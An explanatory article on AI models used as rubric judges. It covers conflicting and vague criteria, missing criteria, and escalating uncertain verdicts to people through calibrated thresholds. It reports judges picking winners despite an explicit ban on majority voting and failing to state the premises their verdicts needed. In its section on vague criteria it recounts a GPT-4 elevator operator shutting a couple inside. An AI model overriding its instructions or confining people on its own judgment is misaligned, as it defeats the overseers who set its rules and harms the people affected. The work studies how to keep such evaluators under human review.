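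The rubric's owner can settle the case by narrowing the weights. If they add that the first two criteria together carry at least 0.6 of the total weight, the interval shrinks to between +0.20 and +0.40, and A wins. Pan and colleagues call such a declared premise an explicit completion. When a judge picks a winner without declaring the premise the verdict needs, they call it silent value completion. This second term describes only the verdict, not the model's reasoning.

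Often a rubric implies only that each criterion has some positive weight. The test then reduces to the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The result model compares a new case with a precedent in nearly the same way, but limits on the weights can settle some conflicts that the result model would leave undecided.

At the refund desk, the test supports neither approval nor refusal for a late customer with a receipt. The test assumes that criteria can be added together. If one criterion is a veto, or matters only when another is met, the rubric needs a different test.

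### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models withhold a verdict when criteria conflict. Its tasks are simple, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, and a program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges received a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, so they did not have to assess the answers themselves. They also received the strict Pareto rule and an explicit ban on weights, priorities and majority voting.

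Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, judged 4,200 pairs of answers. They made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion or the two were equal. On the other 1,345 pairs, the criteria favored different answers, and the share in which a model still named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

The researchers then swapped the two answers and ran the test again. In 577 instances, a model chose the same answer both times, always the one that met more criteria. In effect, the models applied the majority rule that their instructions prohibited. Those 577 make up about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported choices in the original order. Jwa and colleagues' check looks for verdicts that change when the answers swap places, so it would have caught about three quarters of the unsupported choices and missed the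 most systematic ones.

Switching on reasoning almost eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts, and still named the winner whenever there was one.

These results depend on an explicit rule, which most rubrics lack. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger reasoning model, the text of the answers for 200 conflicts, showing the answers to each conflict in both orders. With the rule, it named no winners in 400 attempts. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of 400 attempts (44%), and in 119 of these (29.8% of the 400) it didn't state the premise that its choice required. The reply format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

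In all 176, the model's own criterion scores showed the conflict. An operator could therefore let the model score each criterion and have an ordinary program decide whether the scores support a verdict. Pan and colleagues recommend this, and it seems clearly better than asking the model for an overall winner. The program takes very little computation, and anyone can check its result by hand.

A program that applies a rubric's rule to a model's scores cannot correct those scores. MultiPref is a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. In 23 pairs, all four raters found the same conflict between these criteria. GPT-6.1-sol was given the strict Pareto rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts on these pairs, and three other reasoning models did so in 54% to 86% of theirs. Every one of these verdicts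 followed correctly from the model's own scores, which showed no conflict, so a program that applied the rule to those scores would have accepted them all.

### Supported verdicts that people reject

A verdict can have full support and still differ from what the intended person would decide. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref without any AI judge. They applied the strict Pareto rule to each rater's criterion scores and compared the result with the same rater's overall preference. The two differed in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the number rose to 780 (28.8%). Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar increase, so averaging did not cause it.

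People therefore seem to agree with the rule when it is applied using their own judgment of each criterion. At the refund desk, a manager might accept "approve if the seller is at fault" without exception and still reject many of the evaluator's approvals, because the two disagree about when a seller is at fault. A check for support would not detect any of these disagreements.

Declaring weights has a cost too. HUMAINE is a dataset in which people compare chatbots on four criteria: task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust and safety. Pan and colleagues tried three sets of permitted weights on 30,425 comparisons:

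| Permitted weights | Three criteria against one | Comparisons decided | Disagreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights (strict Pareto) | Not decided | 78.0% | 0.87% |
| Between 0.20 and 0.40 each | Decided | 80.5% | 0.97% |
| Safety 0.10 to 0.55, the others 0.10 to 0.40 | Decided unless safety is the one | 79.7% | 0.92% |

The middle column follows from the limits on the weights. If no criterion may weigh more than 0.40, any three together weigh at least 0.60 and always outweigh the fourth. If safety may weigh 0.55, the other three may together weigh as little as 0.45, so they don't outweigh safety under every weighting.

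The overall disagreement rate hardly changes, but it is much higher among the 756 comparisons that the second set of weights newly decided, where the verdict differed from the rater's in 3.9% of cases. An operator who looks only at the overall rate could loosen the rules step by step without noticing that each new batch of automatic decisions is worse than the last.

Many people can't state weights, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Pan and colleagues used up to four choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters to infer which weights each rater would allow. For two raters, no weighting fitted their choices. For the others, the inferred weights settled 110 more of the 4,847 comparisons, and 15% of the new verdicts the researchers could check were wrong. A few rulings on conflicts thus give some evidence of a manager's priorities, but not enough to decide the next conflict reliably.

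### Vague criteria

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When the model learned of a lockdown during a virus outbreak, it shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later let them out because confinement by then seemed to do more harm than good. The model made opposite decisions under the same law because its reading of "harm" changed.

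To measure this kind of ambiguity, He and colleagues assemble a panel of "reasonable interpreters" who all judge whether the same answer complies with the same rule. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical basis, and does not contradict itself. The measure of disagreement is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of the panel that reached verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if the panel is unanimous and 1 if it splits evenly. A split of four to one gives 0.72.

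The panel has two versions. One consists of five different language models with no guidance on interpretation. The other is a single model that applies twelve strategies adapted from the principles lawyers use to read statutes, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. The second version isolates the effect of interpretation better, because different models may also disagree when one of them has made a mistake.

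D is 0 whenever all the readings lead to the same verdict, even if the rubric is vague. For example, if an earlier refund already rules a customer out, doubt about their bank statement does not raise D. This makes D a more useful trigger for escalation than a search for vague words.

He and colleagues tested 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models, using real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one requiring answers to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. An evaluator that escalated every split verdict under such rules would escalate most cases.

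Instructions on how to read a rule reduced disagreement among the models, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that brought the twelve readings closer together. They then measured the average disagreement on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting:

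| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |

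Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the meaning of the rule on torture arguably did change. The revision turned a duty to speak out against torture into a ban on promoting it. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so readers could disagree about whether it complies with the original wording, but it plainly complies with the new one.

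A marketplace could likewise define a receipt as "a document from the seller that shows the date and price". Every reader would then refuse the bank statement, but the manager might have wanted to accept it. In their paper, He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the new rule matches its author's intent. An evaluator should therefore not rewrite its own rubric to remove disagreement. It can use the disagreement to find the vague word and ask someone what it should mean.

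Other evidence suggests that disagreement between models often does come from the wording. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement). The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. In one case, the judges differed over whether an educational answer about loan decisions needed a financial disclaimer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that strong disagreement in models' behaviour was a good predictor of faults in the rules.

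Agreement among models is weaker evidence that a rule is clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It examined the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, had made on criteria with graded levels. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, they may also share a reading that the rule's author would reject, and polling a panel of them would then reveal no ambiguity.

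### From vague rules to silent ones

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) borrow the legal idea of discretion, the freedom a judge has where the law does not dictate the result. They sort pairs of answers into three groups: consensus, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; conflict, where principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either. They point out that more specific principles may conflict less but will more often have no bearing on the choice, while adding principles reduces indifference but probably creates more conflicts.

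One study applied 21 principles, drawn from an exercise in which members of the public proposed rules for chatbots, to two datasets in which people had chosen between pairs of answers. GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Even where they favoured the same answer, people had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in the first dataset and 14.4% in the second.

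Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh, because neither dataset came with a full list of principles and these 21 were not the instructions the people had followed. Some of the choices may have been careless, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some principles. But others may have rested on a consideration that none of the 21 principles covers. When a person rejects an answer that every criterion favours, the rubric may lack a criterion.

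### Missing criteria

One way to find criteria missing from a rubric is to generate many candidates and check which ones the rubric lacks. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studied how well this works for due diligence, the review of documents before buying a company or signing a large contract. Experts had written a list of 58 to 73 criteria for each task, such as whether a memo's summary gives the total contract value. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, without giving it the experts' lists for those four.

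Their system searches the documents using several processes. One proposes criteria freely, another goes through the contract provision by provision, another follows people and companies across documents, and another checks whether the final report reflects each stated fact. A further process restores details such as dates and amounts that earlier drafts had lost. In one example, a text mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but the accompanying table lists six worth $1.775 million. A useful criterion would require the reviewer to point out the discrepancy.

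The system produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which on average covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. A working rubric can't hold nearly that many candidates, so the system ranked them without using the experts' list. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. When the researchers used the experts' list to choose 60 candidates from the same pool, those 60 covered 87.6%. The pool therefore covered about four fifths of the experts' criteria that the system's shorter rubric missed, but the system had not selected the right candidates.

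The size of this gap partly reflects a weak selection method. The system scored each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, which favoured requirements that appeared many times in slightly different words over unusual ones. Auto-Rubric's coding rate, which rewards variety, might have done better. The comparison also sets a high bar for any selector, since the one that reached 87.6% had seen the answers. But having a language model prune the list, the obvious alternative, worked less well than the system's method. It removed useful criteria that appeared only rarely, and the resulting set was worse than the full pool.

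Each new way the system searched the documents added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, whereas generating more candidates in the existing ways added at most 1.5. For an evaluator, this suggests that asking a model to check the file in different ways will help more than asking it ten times what the rubric has missed.

The figures come from only four tasks in one field. The same language model that generated the candidates also decided whether each one matched an expert's criterion. The exact percentages could easily change with human judges, although the gap appeared in all four tasks.

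### Can an evaluator notice an omission on its own?

Without a reference list, an evaluator can probably propose the missing criterion but cannot reliably tell that it matters. Suppose the file in the repeat customer case mentions that the manufacturer has recalled the product. A model that goes through the file fact by fact would probably propose "Has the manufacturer recalled the product?", but it might also propose criteria about the colour of the box, the courier and the customer's tone. If it escalated whenever the rubric didn't cover a fact, it would escalate every request.

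A more selective evaluator could judge the request again with each proposed criterion added and escalate only if the verdict changed. Adding the recall might change the verdict, but adding the colour of the box should not. Kelsen's objection applies here because the procedure relies on the model's own sense of what matters. It has less force, though, because the evaluator would use that sense only to ask a person a question, not to depart from the rubric. None of these studies tested such a procedure, so we don't know how many useless questions it would produce.

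The evaluator could also compare the rubric's verdict with an overall judgement made without the rubric. Buyl and colleagues' results suggest using a different model for this. GPT-4o went against a consensus of the principles in less than 1% of cases. This is unsurprising because GPT-4o had also decided what the principles favoured. On one of the datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Using a different model will therefore produce more disagreements, but some will only reflect different readings of the same principles.

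Neither method helps if the file contains no trace of the recall. In one of the due diligence tasks used for development, Karkehabadi and colleagues found that about a fifth of the requirements the system still missed depended on knowledge from outside the documents.

### What "cannot assess" options achieve

Many judges have no way to report a problem with the rubric even if they detect one. The judge in *RubricArmor* can only pass or fail a criterion and is instructed not to add requirements that the criterion does not state. In one prompt from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the judge must answer 1 or 0 and ignore every other aspect of quality. Such instructions are useful because they stop the judge from letting a general impression affect every criterion. But a judge that follows them and reads about the recall has nowhere to mention it.

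Some systems also let a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. One is the free software for rubric-based evaluation presented in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The operator chooses whether the software then skips the criterion, gives it zero, gives it partial credit or counts it as failed. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets three while the judge cannot assess the fourth. The answer scores a perfect 3 out of 3 if the software skips the fourth criterion, and 3 out of 4 if it counts that criterion as failed. Both results are ordinary numbers, and none of the four settings sends the case to a person. The benchmark tests in *Autorubric* generally skipped such criteria.

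Judges also rarely use the option. In their comparison of rubric judges, Rao and Callison-Burch offered it on 1,225 yes-or-no judgements about chemistry answers and health advice, and none of the three language models or two decision models chose it. The instructions said it was for insufficient evidence and told the language models to use it rarely.

On criteria with graded levels, the option was "Cannot assess / not applicable", and each judge chose it between 12 and 36 times in over 3,400 judgements. Most of these abstentions made sense. The largest group were about whether a chatbot had recovered from its own errors, in conversations where it may not have made any. Human raters had often marked this criterion as not applicable too. Jev abstained on all seven conversations where at least two of the five raters had done so, and on only three of the ten where no rater had. It answered in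 the remaining eight of the 25 conversations and was wrong every time.

The words "not applicable" may explain the difference, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that the two sets of tests also differed in their scales, their material and the instruction to use the option rarely. Finding out would require testing both wordings on the same cases.

Even a well-used option of this kind would catch only some gaps. It suits a missing delivery date or a criterion that doesn't apply. It doesn't help with a late customer who has a receipt, because the judge can assess both criteria and the problem is how to combine them. It doesn't help with the recall either, because there is no criterion for the judge to mark. "Insufficient evidence" is the wrong description for a bank statement, because the judge has the document but lacks a definition. An operator could give the judge a separate label for an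 unclear term and a separate field for important facts that no criterion covers, then leave conflicts to a program that compares the scores.

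## How does escalation by uncertainty work, and what does it guarantee?

AI judges seldom choose a "cannot assess" option, but an operator can estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong and send the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, in which a model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. This method doesn't require comparing a case with precedents or criteria, so it works the same way whatever the evaluator has stored.

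### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a verdict is wrong, L the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. A review costs R, and deciding without one costs pL on average, so the operator should escalate when

p × L > R, or p > R / L

If a review counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10, the operator should escalate every case with more than a 10% chance of error. At a 30% chance, the average loss from deciding automatically is 3, so a review saves 2. At 4%, the average loss is 0.4, so a review would increase the loss by 0.6.

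This assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong with probability e, a review removes only part of the risk, and the rule becomes (p − e) × L > R. If reviewers err 5% of the time, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 15%. The threshold should also depend on the stakes. If a review costs $2 and reviewers make no errors, a $10 refund is worth checking when the chance of error exceeds 20%, and a $400 refund when it exceeds 0.5%.

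Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 refund requests and somehow knows the chance of error in each. It is 2% for 600 requests, 8% for 200, 20% for 100 and 45% for the last 100. With the same costs of 1 and 10, the marketplace has these options:

| Requests automated | Automated share | Expected errors | Error rate among automated requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 1,000 |
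| Safest 600 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% | 520 |
| Safest 800 | 80% | 28 | 3.5% | 480 |
| Safest 900 | 90% | 48 | 5.3% | 580 |
| All | 100% | 93 | 9.3% | 930 |

The cost rule automates 800 requests, which has the lowest total cost. A manager who instead asked for "at most 10% errors" could automate every request, at almost twice the cost. The manager's limit applies to the average error rate, not to each request as the cost rule's 10% does, so low error rates on the many easy requests can offset high ones on some very doubtful requests. Most methods with guarantees limit the average.

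*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It assigns each case to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, and looks for the cheapest division that keeps errors below a limit. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut costs by 78.5% compared with using people for everything, with errors below 5%. But this error rate covers all cases, including those decided by people, whose decisions it counts as correct. If an evaluator decided a fifth of the cases and got a quarter of those wrong, the overall rate would still be 5%. An operator should check which cases an advertised error rate covers.

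### Where the confidence score comes from

Nobody knows the true chance of error, so the evaluator needs a score that stands in for it. There are five main sources:

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the word it gives as its verdict.
- Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Repeated sampling runs the judge several times and measures how often it returns the same verdict.
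- Simulated annotators are copies of the judge that have each seen a few past decisions by a different person. The score is the average probability they give the verdict.
- A probe is a small statistical model that predicts from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a case, whether the verdict is right.

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An operator who applies the cost rule directly to the score needs good calibration, but good ranking is enough if the operator sets the threshold with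 human labels.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured both properties for GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured them for Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, on pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. *SCOPE* also tested averaging the token probabilities from both orders of the two answers, which lowers the score when the judge favours an answer because of its position.

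| Score | GPT-4-turbo: calibration error | GPT-4-turbo: AUROC | Qwen2.5-14B: calibration error | Qwen2.5-14B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.196 | 0.731 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.548 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Repeated sampling | – | – | 0.212 | 0.464 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.039 | 0.755 | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Average of both orders | – | – | 0.174 | 0.777 |

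Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence had the lowest calibration error in its column but was useless for choosing which cases to escalate. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for every case, so it gives no basis for escalating one case over another.

Simulated annotators worked much better for GPT-4-turbo than for Qwen2.5-14B. Imitating people may also contribute less to their advantage than their name implies. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' decisions with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error was still only 0.079, so most of the improvement over token probability came from varying the examples.

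Probes look promising but need access to the model's internals, which operators of commercial models usually lack. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes on one collection of judgements and tested them on others. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the calibration errors were:

| Test data | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
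| Questions with correct answers, same collection | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench (new and hard) | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new and easy) | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The probe was too cautious on RewardBench, where the judge was nearly always right. Such caution would cause some unnecessary reviews, which is usually a less serious mistake than overconfidence.

Stated confidence has become much more useful in recent models, but confident errors are still common. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a verdict and probabilities, and the probabilities had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks. However, GPT-6 gave at least 90% confidence to 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%. A system that escalated only verdicts below 90% confidence would miss all of these errors.

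Confidence was almost uninformative when Li and colleagues asked judges whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims, without giving them reference material. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. The decision model Jev agreed 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance, so no confidence threshold could have separated its good verdicts from its bad ones.

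Agreement within a panel of judges has a similar weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reports errors even where a panel strongly agreed. It combines three other signals to find these errors, including whether small changes to the input change the verdict.

### Setting the threshold with human labels

Because raw scores are unreliable, an operator can choose the threshold by checking the judge against people. Jung and colleagues introduced a way to do this for language-model judges that comes with a guarantee:

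1. Collect a calibration set of several hundred cases, drawn at random from the cases the judge will face, with a human label for each.
2. Run the judge on them and record its verdicts and confidence.
3. Choose a limit α on the rate of disagreement with people, and an accepted chance δ that the procedure will produce a threshold that breaks the limit.
4. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the n cases that pass it and the k cases among them where the judge and the human label differ.
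5. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound allows for luck in the choice of calibration cases. It is the largest rate r for which

P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, r) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each have a probability r of error. In words, it is the highest true rate at which so few errors would still not be too surprising.

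Suppose the marketplace has 500 labelled requests and sets both α and δ to 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Requests that pass | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.2% | Continue |
| 0.80 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.7% | Continue |
| 0.70 | 380 | 34 | 8.9% | 11.1% | Stop |

The marketplace keeps the threshold of 0.80 and automates about 60% of its requests. It rejects 0.70 because, although the observed rate at that threshold is below 10%, the true rate could plausibly be above 10%.

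Jung and colleagues used three judges, starting with the cheapest. If a judge is not confident enough, the case goes to the next one, and if all three are unsure, the case is left undecided. On summaries, with 500 labels and a target of 90% agreement with the majority of annotators, the judges decided 55.7% of cases. Over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases, they met the target 90.8% of the time, above the 90% that a δ of 10% requires. GPT-4 alone, with its threshold set by the observed rate instead of the upper bound, decided 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. On conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85%, the three judges decided 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs.

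People also agreed less with one another on the chatbot cases that the AI judges declined to decide, so some of the judges' uncertainty reflected human disagreement and not just the judges' limitations.

### More automation from the same labels

The upper bound makes the method cautious. Badshah and colleagues replace it in *SCOPE* with a simpler condition:

k ≤ αn − 1

In the marketplace example, this allows up to 37 disagreements among the 380 requests that pass the threshold of 0.70. There were 34, so the marketplace could use that threshold and automate 76% of its requests instead of 60%.

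In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. The upper bound ensures that at least 90% of calibrations produce a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit. The condition in *SCOPE* keeps the error rate within the limit on average over many calibrations, but an operator calibrates only once. For one specialised judge on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% against a limit of 10%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so an operator could easily have ended up with 12%.

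The researchers used 2,000 pairs of answers from each of three benchmarks, half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the division 1,000 times. With a limit of 10%, the results were:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: automated share | Qwen2.5-7B: error | Llama-3.1-70B: automated share | Llama-3.1-70B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 9.7% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 9.9% | 58.3% | 9.9% |
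| RewardBench | 59.4% | 9.9% | 93.5% | 9.9% |

The guarantee also holds for weak judges, which stay within the limit by escalating more cases. A stricter limit can send far more cases to people. On MT-Bench, the larger model's automated share is 79.0% with a limit of 15% but only 7.2% with a limit of 5%. Current models would probably automate more than these older ones, but the same trade-off applies.

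Human mistakes in the calibration set also reduce automation. When Badshah and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the labels, the larger model's automated share on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 2.2%. The reversed labels made the judge appear to make more errors than it did, so the method became stricter.

*SCOPE* reports that Trust or Escalate automates only 17% to 23% of MT-Bench cases. This probably understates how many cases the older method can automate, because the comparison used the number of votes among five simulated annotators as the score, which can take only three values. Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities instead.

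*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a step before a case goes to a person. The judge assesses whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below one threshold, it receives three web search results and judges again. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains. Searching suits cases that lack a fact, such as a delivery date, but not cases that need a ruling nobody has made.

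They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with 100 random divisions and a δ of 5%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as the judge of its own answers, with a limit of 20%:

| Dataset | Automated share without search | Automated share with search | Error with search | Automated share under the strict guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
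| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

The last column matters because the method tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the one that automates the most. The upper bound is valid for any pair chosen in advance, but when many are tried, some will pass by luck. The strict version corrects for this, which removes most of the automation on the two harder datasets. The correction is probably too severe, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases, and average errors stayed below the limit without it. Still, the large automated shares come without the full guarantee. With a limit of 10%, the strict version automates at most 1% of cases on any of the four datasets.

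The labels in this experiment came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference answer. The figures therefore measure agreement with that model, and the researchers did not test the step in which a person takes over.

### What the guarantee covers

Under all three methods, the evaluator's average rate of disagreement with the calibration labels should stay below α among the cases it decides, provided that new cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. The technical condition is usually exchangeability, which means that swapping a new case with a calibration case would not change the probabilities. Because the guarantee covers only the average, any particular verdict can still be wrong, and the error rate can still be high for a particular kind of case.

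Suppose the marketplace's evaluator decides 10,000 refund requests, including 100 for recalled products:

| Request | Automated | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | 9,900 | 450 | 4.5% |
| Recalled product | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The evaluator meets a 5% error limit overall, but it is right no more than half the time on recalled products. Under the cost rule, the marketplace should review all 100 of these requests, because the reviews would cost 100 and the errors cost 500. But when a request's recorded facts match an earlier refusal, nothing in them signals uncertainty. A calibration set of 500 automated requests would include about five recalled products, too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

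In this example the guarantee is true but hides the problem. If the manufacturer announces its first recall after the calibration, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a large recall then raises the share of recalled products to 20%. With the same error rates, about 1,364 of the next 10,000 verdicts (13.6%) would be wrong.

### What happens when the cases change

Small differences between the calibration cases and new cases may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The judges still met each target in more than 90% of runs, though they decided slightly fewer cases automatically.

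A change in difficulty does more damage. In *SCOPE*, thresholds set on the easy RewardBench and used on the two harder benchmarks produced error rates of 15% to 20%, up to twice the limit. Thresholds set on the harder benchmarks and used on RewardBench produced error rates of 3.5% to 6.7%, which is safe but leads to unnecessary reviews.

Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. At the refund desk, a set containing both "approve" and "refuse" would be a reason to escalate. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calibrated such sets for quality scores on one collection of summaries and tested them on another, where most settings missed the 90% target. The guarantee can also fail when the cases stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the sets contained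 the right answer only 74% of the time, not 90%, after a model was shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer. An operator who calibrates an evaluator on its own and then shows it other evaluators' verdicts could face the same problem.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on nine kinds of changed data, with three training runs each. It set thresholds using a limit of 10% and much the same step-by-step procedure as *Trust or Escalate*. With token probability as the score, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests. This fell to 5 when the score also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, so a better score helps even when the guarantee no longer holds.

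Another of their tests is closer to a gap in stored criteria. They removed the correct option, so every available answer was wrong. With the better confidence score, the smaller model still answered 64% of the cases and the larger one 83%. These models have at most 4 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do better. But the confidence score measures how clearly one option beats the others, so it can be high even when that option is wrong.

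### What the repairs need to know

One way to address these failures is to give each kind of case its own threshold and guarantee. The operator must then list the kinds in advance, recognise which kind each new case belongs to, and have enough labels for each. For a limit of 5% and a δ of 10%, the upper bound requires at least 45 automated calibration cases of each kind, even if the judge makes no mistakes on them. If one request in 500 concerns a recalled product, the marketplace would need about 22,500 requests to collect 45. Until then, it could send every request about a recalled product to a person, but only if somebody had already identified recalls as a separate kind of case.

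Using many small groups also makes the results unstable. With 24 groups, *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) found that the results in each group were close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Merging similar groups made the results more stable but gave up the exact guarantee for each group.

Reweighting keeps the old labels but weights each calibration case by how much more or less common its kind has become. If recalled products rise from 1% of requests to 20%, each recalled product in the calibration set counts 20 times. The operator must know the new proportions and assume that the judge's error rate for each kind has not changed. *CS-WCP* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the proportions. Reweighting cannot account for recalled products if the calibration set contains none.

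The most direct fix is to collect new labels and recalibrate, which need not take many labels. Li and colleagues used about 100 from each new kind of work to decide when Jev should pass a case to GPT-6. Setting the threshold by a cautious bound instead of the observed rate cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. On two new kinds of work, the two models together matched GPT-6's accuracy, but Jev had to pass 74% of the cases to GPT-6.

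Recalibration helps only if someone notices that the cases have changed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah and colleagues) calls for it after any change of task, judge or judged model, and an operator will know about most of those. Changes in the cases are harder to see. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of verdicts in each batch of 50 cases with the usual mix. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how often each answer was correct, which checks based on confidence had missed. It would not detect the recalled products. At one request in 500, they would appear in only about one batch in ten, and a single refusal looks like all the others.

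Saeed and colleagues also found that the simplest precaution worked best. They set one threshold on familiar data and another on two unfamiliar datasets, then applied the stricter one to every case. With their full score, this reduced the larger model's failures from 6 of 27 tests to 2, while the share of cases it automated fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes that nobody has seen.

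## Do uncertainty and lack of precedent pick out the same cases?

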